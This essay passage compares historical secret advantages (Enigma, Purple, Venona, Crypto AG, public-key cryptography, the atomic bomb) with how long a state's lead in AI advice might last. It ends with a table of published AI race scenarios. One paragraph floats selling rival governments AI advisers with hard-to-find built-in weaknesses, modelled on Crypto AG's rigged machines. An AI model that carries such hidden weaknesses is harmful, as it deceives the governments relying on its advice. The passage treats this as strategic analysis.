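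The leader therefore keeps the capability after the rival discovers it. The rival can protect the secrets that the leader's model draws on, and if it has a copy of the model, it may be able to predict some of the advice. But changing its own ciphers doesn't make the leader's model worse at reasoning.

Good decisions can also pass for skill or luck. A well-timed concession in trade talks doesn't need explaining the way fighters do when they meet an admiral's plane hundreds of miles from their base, because a capable minister might have thought of the concession and the government can truthfully give ordinary reasons for it. Some uses of AI would still look suspicious. If a government returned detailed objections to a 600-page draft treaty within an hour, the other side would guess that a machine had read it.

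### How many decisions a rival has to watch

A rival could try to detect an AI adviser from the leader's record. Suppose 55% of the leader's decisions used to succeed, and good AI advice raises this to 70%. Each success is then 0.70 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.27 times as likely with the adviser as without it, and each failure is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67 times as likely. The rival multiplies these ratios together as it watches. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the adviser, it needs on average about

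ln 20 ÷ [0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.55) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.45)] ≈ 63 decisions.

| Success rate with the adviser (55% without) | Decisions needed for 20-to-1 evidence | Time at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 590 | 59 years |
| 70% | About 63 | 6 years |
| 90% | About 10 | 1 year |

Even after seeing 20-to-1 evidence, a rival that initially saw only a 5% chance that the leader had such an adviser would think it about as likely as not. The rival would also need to know the leader's old success rate and decide what counts as a success, which is hard in foreign policy. The calculation only shows that the leader's decisions have improved. A new foreign minister, a well-placed spy or a weaker opponent could have the same effect.

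Six years is far longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so budgets, contracts, leaks or announcements, rather than the leader's decisions, would usually reveal the adviser. The Pentagon's Thunderforge contract and the number of GenAI.mil users, for example, are both public. A secret adviser for a few dozen officials would leave less evidence, but somebody would still have to buy and maintain its chips, and each new user could reveal it.

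These sources seldom show how good the advice is or which decisions it changed. A state will probably find it easier to hide the quality of its AI adviser than the fact that it has one.

### What a rival does after it finds out

Discovery leads first to imitation. A rival that knows an adviser works can move money and chips to building or copying one, and knowing that it can be done makes this easier. If the rival was already building its own adviser, discovery may speed it up only slightly.

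The rival will also strengthen its counter-intelligence. It may look for leaks, restrict what its officials put in writing, and plant false information to mislead the leader's model. Some of this effort may be misdirected. Meyer reports that by 1944 the Germans suspected their own cipher clerks of helping the Allies, and ordered studies of how a traitor could betray the Enigma settings. They made many changes that hindered Allied codebreakers, but never the simple ones that would have shut them out. A rival that mistakes good advice for espionage might similarly spend years looking for a spy who doesn't exist.

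The leader may suffer most from distrust of its offers. Suppose the rival gains 2 points from a fair deal, loses 4 from one with hidden harms, and can't tell the two apart. If it thinks 80% of the leader's offers are fair, it expects to gain 0.8 points by accepting one. Then it learns that the leader has an adviser that is very good at finding terms that do harm only later, and it lowers its estimate to 60%. It now expects to lose 0.4 points by accepting, so it refuses every offer, including the fair ones.

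Both sides then lose deals that would have helped them. The leader can make its offers simpler, or include terms that let the rival withdraw if the results are bad. It could also encourage the rival to check the text with a strong model of its own. A leader that mainly wants agreements may be better off if its rival's adviser is good enough to recognise a fair deal.

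## How long codebreaking advantages lasted, 1932 to 2018

Allied commanders accepted strict rules on Ultra to preserve it, and it lasted until Germany surrendered. Other states have read a rival's messages for between six months and nearly half a century. These cases are some of the best-dated examples of a secret advantage in knowledge. For each, it helps to know when access began, what interrupted it, when and why it ended, and when the victim found out.

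### Enigma in Polish and British hands

The Enigma machine scrambled letters with a set of rotating wheels. All the operators on a radio network used the same settings, which usually changed every day, so codebreakers who understood the machine still had to find the new settings after each change. Polish mathematicians worked out the machine's wiring in December 1932, with help from documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. They read much of the German army's traffic for nearly six years.

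In September 1938, the Germans changed how Enigma operators chose the settings for each message. In December, they increased each operator's set of wheels from three to five. The machine still used three at a time, so the number of possible wheel orders rose from 6 to 60, and the Poles didn't have enough equipment to test them all. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded, the Poles showed the British and French how they had broken Enigma. German investigators learned something of the Polish success during the war, as Meyer's NSA history describes, but Germany kept using Enigma.

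Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, dates regular British decrypts to the spring of 1940. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and later led the official history of British intelligence. In his view, the decrypts contributed nothing to the war for another year. During the Norwegian campaign, the British had plenty of decrypts but lacked secure ways to send them to commanders and people who knew how to use them. He found no substance in claims that they helped in the Battle of Britain.

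Bletchley had to break each network separately, and access to each one came and went. It began reading the German army's messages in North Africa in mid-September 1941 and lost access in early December. It recovered one network in April 1942, but the decrypts came at least a week late until midway through the battle of Gazala that summer. In June the average delay fell to 24 hours. In March 1944, Bletchley broke the cipher used between Berlin and the German commander in the west, but it could not read that link during the Normandy landings in June. It did not regularly read messages sent with the army's new Enigma settings until 17 June, 11 days after the landings began. German air force messages partly made up for this loss. On 10 June they revealed the location of the main armoured force's headquarters, and Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day.

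The longest gap was in the Atlantic. In June 1941, Bletchley began reading German naval messages almost as they were sent, and the navy steered convoys around the waiting submarines. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month between March and June to 120,000 a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that this saved about 350 ships. On 1 February 1942, the submarines switched to an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages for ten months. The effect was clearest that autumn, when the submarines returned from the American coast to the convoy routes and Allied losses rose enormously. Bletchley broke the new settings in December, using codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine, U-559. Bletchley was unable to read the submarines' messages for more than a fifth of the time between June 1941 and the end of the war.

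Reading an enemy's messages didn't always bring an advantage. In March 1943 Bletchley was reading German submarines' messages again, but there were so many submarines that convoys could no longer avoid them.

### Japanese, British and American ciphers

Japan's diplomats began to use a new cipher machine in 1939, which the Americans called Purple. By September 1940, US Army codebreakers had built a working copy without seeing the original, and they read Purple until Japan surrendered in August 1945. In the spring of 1941, a German diplomat in Washington warned that the Americans were reading Japanese messages, but Japan kept the machine after investigating. Its ambassador in Berlin went on sending detailed reports that the Allies could read, and Hinsley says that Japanese reports from Berlin helped them find German divisions in France in early 1944. Congress revealed the secret in its Pearl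 Harbor hearings in late 1945.

American access to JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code, was much less steady. Japanese operators replaced each word with a five-digit number from a codebook and then added another number from a second book. American codebreakers could read useful parts of it by early 1942. In late May, about a week before Midway, Japan introduced a new codebook, and the Americans could not read the code for much of the summer. Japan had planned to switch in April but was slow to distribute the books. If it had kept to its schedule, Nimitz might never have learned of the Midway plan.

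From February 1942, German naval codebreakers also read much of the traffic in Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies used to organise Atlantic convoys. That same month, Britain lost the ability to read German submarines' messages. Bletchley broke the submarines' four-wheel Enigma in mid-December, and within days of that a British change to Naval Cypher No. 3 shut the Germans out until February. Enigma decrypts revealed the leak in the spring of 1943 by showing that the Germans knew things they could only have learned from convoy messages, and the Allies replaced the convoy cipher in June.

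Germany also read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942. Hinsley thinks this helped Rommel surprise the British that January and win at Gazala in the spring.

### Soviet messages and Soviet spies

The American attack on Soviet diplomatic messages, later called *Venona*, began on 1 February 1943 with Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier. It seemed close to hopeless. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and then added random numbers from a pad. If nobody else has the pad and clerks use each page only once, no codebreaker can read the result. But after the German invasion of 1941 the Soviet printers, probably under pressure to produce more pads, made two copies of some pages. If two messages *a* and *b* use the same random numbers *k*, a codebreaker can subtract one from the other:

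(a + k) − (b + k) = a − b.

The random numbers cancel out, leaving the difference between two messages in ordinary code. Separating the two messages was still extremely hard. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), codebreakers first read phrases from Soviet intelligence messages in the summer of 1946. That December, the linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message listing scientists working on the atomic bomb. Venona later helped expose Klaus Fuchs, Julius Rosenberg and the British diplomat Donald Maclean.

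The Soviet Union learned of Venona early. William Weisband, a linguist at the US Army's codebreaking centre, had been a Soviet agent since 1934 and may have revealed the project in 1945. Kim Philby, Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington and also a Soviet agent, followed the search as it narrowed to Maclean and warned him in 1951. The CIA did not receive its first official briefing on Venona until 1953. Some of the people working on the project also knew less about it than Moscow did. Benson (1995), a history written for the NSA, reports that Gardner had orders to hide his results from colleagues whose work supported his.

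After Venona was betrayed, the Soviet Union could warn its agents, but the project continued because the messages were already on file in Virginia. All the readable messages about spies in America dated from 1946 or earlier. The NSA closed the project in October 1980, when the remaining leads were too old to be worth following, and began publishing the roughly 3,000 translations in 1995.

Betrayal did far more damage to the reading of current messages. After the war, American codebreakers read the ciphers of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (2005) compares the results favourably with the successes of the Second World War. During 1948, the Soviet Union changed these systems one after another until the Americans could read none of them. Codebreakers called the loss Black Friday. Accounts date it to 25 August 1948, 29 October 1948 or 20 December 1949, but only the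 October date was a Friday. Benson, who uses the 1949 date for the diplomatic ciphers, treats the story as a legend.

NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes that Weisband probably alerted the Soviet Union. The Soviets may also have had other reasons to act. They had been tightening their security since 1946, and they may have questioned captured German codebreakers about its weaknesses, as the Americans did.

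The longest-lasting Soviet success depended on John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling cipher settings to the KGB in late 1967 and later recruited a friend, a brother and a son. The navy changed its settings every day, but Walker's ring could sell the new ones too. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife reported him. According to *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, Walker did "enormous damage" to the navy's communications security.

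### A company owned by its customers' enemies

In 1951, Boris Hagelin, the founder of the Swiss company Crypto AG, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best cipher machines only to countries that the United States approved. By 1967 the NSA was designing the internal workings of a Crypto machine. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy the company in secret for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020) describes the NSA's design work and the purchase in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation that used internal CIA and BND histories.

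Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The rigged machines produced a stream of characters that seemed random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. More than 120 countries used the company's equipment. At times, including in the 1980s, messages sent on it made up about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought any because they suspected the company had ties to the West.

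The owners' biggest problem was their own engineers. In 1977 Syria's diplomatic messages suddenly became unreadable, apparently because one engineer had gone to Damascus and fixed the machines. The company fired him. Another engineer designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unbreakable. Executives noticed only after fifty machines had been built with it, and they sold those machines to banks.

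Customers became suspicious several times. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina was convinced that its machines were compromised. Crypto sent its scientific adviser, who secretly worked with the NSA, to blame an old speech scrambler instead. "The bluff worked," wrote the CIA's historians. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco, which worried Iran because Libya used the same machines. Six years later, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the scheme. It released him after nine months for $1 million and started buying from Crypto again almost immediately.

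The arrest and the press reports that followed led at least six other countries to cancel or suspend their contracts. The BND became alarmed and sold its share to the CIA in 1993. But many governments never replaced their machines, and the CIA kept receiving intelligence until it sold the company's assets in 2018.

### How long the cases lasted and why they ended

| Case | Access | Length | Interruptions | What ended it | When the victim knew |
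|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish reading of Enigma | December 1932 to December 1938 | 6 years | Minor changes of procedure | Change to the machine | In part, during the war |
| British reading of Enigma | Spring 1940 to May 1945 | 5 years | Frequent; ten months for submarines | End of the war | 1974 |
| American reading of Purple | September 1940 to August 1945 | 5 years | None of note | End of the war | Late 1945 |
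| American reading of JN-25 | Early 1942 to August 1945 | 3½ years | New codebooks, as in summer 1942 | End of the war | September 1945 |
| German reading of US attaché in Cairo | January to June 1942 | 6 months | None known | Change of cipher | Mid-1942 |
| German reading of Naval Cypher No. 3 | February 1942 to June 1943 | 16 months | Two months in winter | Change of cipher | Spring 1943 |
| American reading of Soviet military ciphers | About 1945 to 1948 | About 3 years | Unclear | Change of ciphers, probably after betrayal | By 1948 |
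| Venona | 1946 to 1980 | 34 years | None; the messages were already on file | Age of the messages | Between 1945 and 1949 |
| Soviet use of the Walker ring | Late 1967 to May 1985 | 17½ years | Unclear | A relative's report to the FBI | 1985 |
| CIA and BND ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 to 2018 | 48 years | Engineers' repairs, as in Syria | Falling sales | Suspicions from 1982, proof in 2020 |

Routine changes to cipher settings or equipment interrupted codebreakers' access far more often than they ended it. Such changes shut out the Poles permanently only because the Poles were short of codebreaking equipment. When a state knew that an enemy was reading its cipher, it could end that access quickly by replacing the cipher, as the Allies did in 1943.

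Soviet agents with authorized access ended one codebreaking advantage and created another. Weisband's spying is probably why the Americans lost the ability to read Soviet military messages, and Walker's let the Soviet Union read the US Navy's.

Captured material gave codebreakers access to ciphers more often than it ended that access. Examples include the codebooks from U-559 and a half-burned Soviet codebook that Finnish forces seized in 1941, parts of which Gardner could use. But in July 1942, Australian troops near Alamein captured the German company that intercepted British radio traffic for Rommel. Its files showed the British how careless their own operators had been, and Rommel lost one of his best sources of intelligence.

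Publicity did surprisingly little to end these advantages. The *Chicago Tribune* story about Midway did not make Japan abandon its code, and the CIA did not sell Crypto AG until 2018, 23 years after the *Baltimore Sun* described some of the NSA's dealings with the company.

Three of the ten advantages ended because the enemy surrendered. Nobody knows how long they would have lasted otherwise, so five years is a minimum for Ultra and Purple.

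### Why Ultra stayed secret until 1974

Ultra stopped being useful when Germany surrendered, but the British kept it secret for another 29 years. History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra* reports that Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by early 1944, not counting the officers who received the decrypts. If each of 7,000 people had independently had a 1 in 290,000 chance of revealing the secret each year, the probability of it lasting 29 years would have been only about 50%.

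Personal discretion was part of the reason. Staff had signed the Official Secrets Act, and many did not even tell their husbands or wives. Most also had little to reveal. Someone who had spent three years sorting intercepted messages might not know whether anybody had read them, let alone which battles they had affected.

The British government stayed silent because other countries still used similar cipher machines after the war, and it wanted to read their messages. British intelligence chiefs also feared in 1945 that Germans would say they had not lost fairly, as many had said after the First World War. According to Hinsley, the historians who wrote the standard accounts either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it. Their books described convoys that avoided submarines, and few readers thought to ask how the convoys had done so.

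In 1967, a Polish book disclosed the prewar work on Enigma, but hardly anyone in the West noticed. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, credits two former intelligence officers, Gustave Bertrand of France and F. W. Winterbotham of Britain, with ending the mystery through accounts published in 1973 and 1974 respectively. After that, there seemed little point in hiding the rest, and Britain began to release the decrypts in 1977.

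Germans and the general public did not learn the secret for decades, but one rival government, the Soviet Union, learned it within a few years. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypts to Moscow.

### Cases missing from the record

The median length of the ten cases is about five years and the average about 12, but neither is a good guide to codebreaking in general, because historians are more likely to write about breaks that lasted long enough to affect battles than about ones that lasted a fortnight and left little record. Suppose 90 breaks last three months each and ten last ten years each. The average is about 15 months. If historians write about five of the long breaks and two of the short ones, the average of the breaks they cover is more than seven years.

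Failed codebreaking attempts are missing too. In 1931 a congressman gave the US Navy some 3,000 telegrams from a Soviet trading company in New York, and neither the navy nor the army could read them. Few people remember this failure because it had no consequences.

The missing successes might shift the average the other way, because governments have the most reason to hide the ones that still work. The National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) published a declassified NSA history, and a newspaper reported in its headline that the agency had blacked out its successes. Former officials also told Miller that the CIA had secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. Neither operation is in the table, because almost nothing about them is public.

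### How far an AI adviser resembles a broken code

The long durations in the table are a poor guide to how long a lead in AI advice would last. A codebreaking lead ends when the victim changes its cipher. Germany could have shut out Bletchley at any time with better machines and procedures, and Crypto AG's customers could have bought from someone else, but neither knew they needed to. A lead in AI advice ends when the rival gets an equally good adviser, which can happen even if the rival doesn't know about the leader's, because it is probably trying to build or buy better AI anyway.

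Codebreaking is therefore better evidence about how long a state can keep a capability secret than about how long it can remain the only one to have it. It shows that a government can hide a capability for years, even from an enemy that is looking for it. A leading state might hide its AI adviser just as well and still lose its advantage within months.

Insiders are a danger for AI as they were for codebreaking, and the danger may be worse. Weisband could tell the Soviet Union that its ciphers were unsafe, but he could not hand over the American codebreakers' skill. An engineer who copies a model's weights for a rival hands over the AI itself. Strict secrecy helps only if it keeps out the right people, and the KGB learned of Venona years before the CIA did.

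Victims' reluctance to believe they have been compromised should also carry over to AI. Replacing every cipher machine in a navy or foreign service is expensive, and the people who would have to recommend it are often the ones who declared the machines safe. A laboratory that finds ambiguous signs that its model was stolen has similar reasons to decide that nothing happened. Argentina also made the mistake of letting the seller of its machines judge whether they were secure. A government that rents its AI adviser from a foreign company could easily make the same mistake.

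AI leads may also come and go, as Bletchley's access did. If the leader releases a better model every six months and the rival matches each one two months later, the leader is ahead a third of the time. An unexpected crisis then has only a one-in-three chance of coming while it is ahead. The leader can do better if it chooses the timing, for example by starting trade talks just after it gets a new model.

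British officials needed a year to learn how to use the first decrypts from Bletchley. If officials take that long to learn to use good advice from an AI, a two-month lead will end long before they are ready. A government that has already practised on ordinary commercial models can gain more from a short lead.

Crypto AG suggests that a leader could also stay ahead by keeping the best version of its AI adviser for itself and its friends, as Crypto did with its machines, and selling other governments a version with weaknesses that are hard to find. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with AI. It would probably work best on allies and neutral states, because a main rival would be as wary of the leader's models as the Soviet Union and China were of Crypto's machines.

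## How long secret cryptographic methods and the atomic bomb stayed exclusive

The closest precedents for a lead in AI advice are capabilities that others eventually matched. Government and company cryptographers made two discoveries that outside researchers later made independently. Spies gave the Soviet Union a lot of help in matching the American atomic bomb, but historians still dispute how much they helped it match the hydrogen bomb.

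### Public-key cryptography

Two people exchanging coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which someone had to deliver safely beforehand. In *public-key cryptography*, the receiver publishes a key for locking messages and keeps the key for unlocking them private. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret report in January 1970 that this was possible. He had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks described one on 20 November 1973. Safari Books Online lists both reports.

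Cocks's method works because it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. For example, a receiver who chooses the primes 3 and 11 publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver uses the two primes to work out a private exponent, 7, then calculates 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can split 33 into its primes.

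Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, more than six years after Ellis's report. They also published a way to agree on a secret key over an open line, which Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ had found about two years earlier. In 1977 three researchers at MIT invented RSA, the method in the example above. O'Reilly describes one of Cocks's systems as a variant of RSA, and according to The Aperiodical, Cocks was about four years ahead.

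GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim that it had invented the idea in parallel.

GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its head start. It was still considering possible applications in December 1977, when Ellis wrote a paper quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that the British did not see how the idea could simplify key management and did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. If a lead starts when the leader first uses the method, GCHQ apparently had no lead, because outsiders published the idea before the agency used it.

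### Differential cryptanalysis

The American company IBM made better use of its secret, a powerful attack on ciphers now called *differential cryptanalysis*. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted this cipher for public use in 1977. The designers knew of the attack by 1974, when no outsider had published it.

DES mixes a message with a secret key 16 times, which makes a single message hard to trace. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference between them. Wherever the cipher adds the key, the key cancels out of the difference, as the random numbers did in Venona. The cipher also passes each message through scrambling tables, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one table, a particular input difference can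 arise from 32 pairs of inputs, and eight of those pairs give the same output difference, so the attacker can predict that output difference with a probability of 1/4. The attacker multiplies such probabilities over all the rounds to find the most likely final difference, encrypts pairs of messages until it appears, and then works out parts of the key.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), an account by one of the cipher's designers, explains that IBM strengthened the tables in DES against differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret to preserve an American advantage in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness in DES. Some also worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, so publishing DES revealed part of the secret.

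Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated 19 July 1990, described the attack about 16 years after IBM knew of it. The attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher held up well, because even their improved attack needed about 160 trillion chosen messages.

These 16 years are how long researchers working in the open took to find the method. Soviet codebreakers could have found it much earlier and kept it secret, as the Americans did. The same is true of public-key cryptography, so both gaps may overstate the lead over a rival state.

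### The atomic bomb and its forecasters

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. American officials and scientists had tried hard to predict that date. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) collect their forecasts.

| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb |
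|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 and August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its last forecast five days before the Soviet test. Its analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. They also had a report that a chemical plant in East Germany was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only three to five tons of such calcium a year. Because the report didn't fit the surveys, they concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

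Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew how hard the engineering had been and that the Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. But he underestimated how much Stalin would make a ruined country sacrifice for the bomb. Developers of a secret AI adviser could make the same mistake, since they know every difficulty they overcame but know much less about their rivals.

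### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet project received excellent intelligence, most famously from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). By that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five to six years without him, so he shortened it by a fifth to a third.

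Some historians think that spies made an even bigger difference. John Earl Haynes argues in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that the Soviets learned which methods worked, avoided approaches that had failed for the Americans, and needed only a fraction of the time, money and people. The claim about time is hard to accept, because Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and got a bomb four years later, which is about how long the Americans had taken. Espionage may have helped the Soviets match the American pace despite the damage of the war.

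David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though more slowly. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, told The Independent that his team had its own design but copied the American one because it had already worked. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, doubts that anyone can quantify how much time the intelligence saved. In the comments on his *Why spy?* (2015), he notes that the Soviets redid all the work themselves, and that most of the effort goes into making the uranium or plutonium.

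If the physicists had needed three years to design a bomb on their own and one year with stolen drawings, but the plutonium took four years either way, the theft would have saved no time. In reality, the spies also sent some information about making the material, so they probably saved some time, but Dean's figure of two years looks high. The 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany may have helped as much as many of the secrets. According to Holloway, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought the uranium had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

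Stolen secrets also took time to have an effect. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Later, Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so he passed it on as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars (Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995)).

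### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. The United States tested one in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a similar two-stage bomb three years later, in November 1955, but it had already tested a simpler one, which yielded 0.4 megatons, in August 1953. CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* count from the 1953 test and put the gap at nine months. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, observe that American experts, partly for nationalistic reasons, quickly add that the 1953 device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. Whether a rival's AI adviser is comparable could be just as contentious.

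Espionage may have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American design, and Moscow set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. One group saw the stolen design and spent years on it, but the design could not work. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the group that had not seen it, invented the bomb that the Soviets tested in 1953.

Historians disagree about how the Soviets reached the two-stage design in early 1954, three years after the Americans. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* calls it suspicious that several Soviet physicists had such a rare idea at the same time. In an article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested that fallout from the 1952 test could have revealed the principle to the Soviets. Bethe agreed at once, but Carson Mark, who had worked on the American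 bomb, doubted it (Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*).

The Russian archives mostly support independent invention. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Fuchs passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, which later became central, but that neither side yet saw its importance. In November 1955, the Soviet project's leaders told the government that they did not know whether the Americans had the same design, though they thought it likely. They probably would not have written this if they had stolen the American design.

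### What set the pace

| Capability | Gap | Did the outsiders know it was possible? | Scarce material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | More than 6 years | No | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | No | None |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Yes, from August 1945 | Uranium and plutonium |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 years | They suspected it | Lithium-6 and heavy hydrogen |

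The two cryptographic ideas stayed exclusive for longer than the bombs, even though they needed only a few clever people and the bombs needed a whole industry. The best explanation is that nobody outside knew there was anything to find. Before Hiroshima, by Holloway's estimate, the Soviet bomb project had about 1,000 people or fewer. By 1951 it had more than 600,000, about half of whom were looking for uranium or mining it. Similarly, when Soviet physicists recommended building a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, Beria did nothing. Stalin signed the orders within about four weeks of President Truman announcing the American programme on 31 January 1950.

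After the war, many scientists argued that the bomb's only real secret was that it worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves and other generals replied that a rival would still need years to rediscover the industrial methods. Both sides were partly right. The news made the Soviets pursue a bomb in earnest, but they still needed four years to build one.

The number of people working on a problem matters too. GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography for nearly four years before it had a practical cipher. After Diffie and Hellman published the same idea, outsiders found a practical cipher in about a year. GCHQ may have taken longer only because Cocks didn't look at the problem sooner, but open publication clearly reaches more people who might solve it. Differential cryptanalysis also stayed out of the open literature for 14 years, until a Dutch researcher used part of it in 1988.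 By the end of 1990, two other teams had published the method.

### Reasoning models after o1

AI developers have copied some advances far more quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI also reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success shows others that something is possible and leads them to put more work into it.

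Companies trying to copy o1 had nearly every advantage. OpenAI had announced what the model could do, and many well-funded companies were working on similar problems and already had chips. But the four-month gap is measured from the public release, and OpenAI's staff had the technique earlier. If a government had kept o1 secret, its rivals would probably have taken longer than four months, because they would have had no announcement to spur them on. Still, a gap of 16 years is very hard to imagine, because so many people were trying to improve language models.

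Fuchs's drawings were like stolen training methods, because the Soviets still had to build the bomb. Nobody in these cases stole a finished product, which is what a thief gets by copying a model's weights.

### Why these cases give no rate

The four gaps in the table are too few to give a reliable average. Their mean is about seven years, but it falls to a little over four without differential cryptanalysis. Even if all four gaps came from a single process with the same chance of a match every year, a 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about 3 to 27 years.

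These cases came from different processes. The two bombs involved the same countries and many of the same scientists. There are also about as many possible explanations as cases, so nobody can separate the effect of knowing that something is possible from the effects of money, materials and spies.

As with codebreaking, the record leaves out secrets that are still kept, and the dates of the known cases can change. When GCHQ disclosed its work, Schneier noted that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography earlier. Historians did not identify a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos until 2019, 70 years after the first Soviet atomic test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

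## What published AI race scenarios assume about leads and theft

Because history gives no reliable rate of spread, several writers have written scenarios of how an AI race might go. They had to assume how far ahead the leader starts, what the rival steals and how much the theft helps. By December 2026, some of their guesses could be checked against events.

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series whose chapter on security is *Lock Down the Labs*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI rivalry to nuclear deterrence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published a month later, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes one future in which the United States is far ahead of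 China and one in which it is not. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a plan for slowing the race down.

| Work | Lead at the start | What the rival takes | Effect on the lead | Security assumed | Main uses of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | American, but leaking away | Insights now, weights later | No single figure | That of a start-up | Military superiority |
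| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No fixed figure | Weights, with terrorists as the main worry | No single figure | Enough to stop terrorists | Dangerous to use, because rivals would sabotage the leader |
| *AI 2027* | Six months | Insights for years, weights once | Cuts it by three or four months | RAND's level 3 at the time of the theft | AI research, hacking, later weapons and advice |
| *2028* | At least several months | Models' answers, and chips | A few months instead of 12 to 24 | Not discussed | Hacking and defence, deterrence, setting rules |
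| *AI 2040* | Limited by agreement | Less to steal | Does not apply | Governments monitor computing | Safety, through a slower pace |

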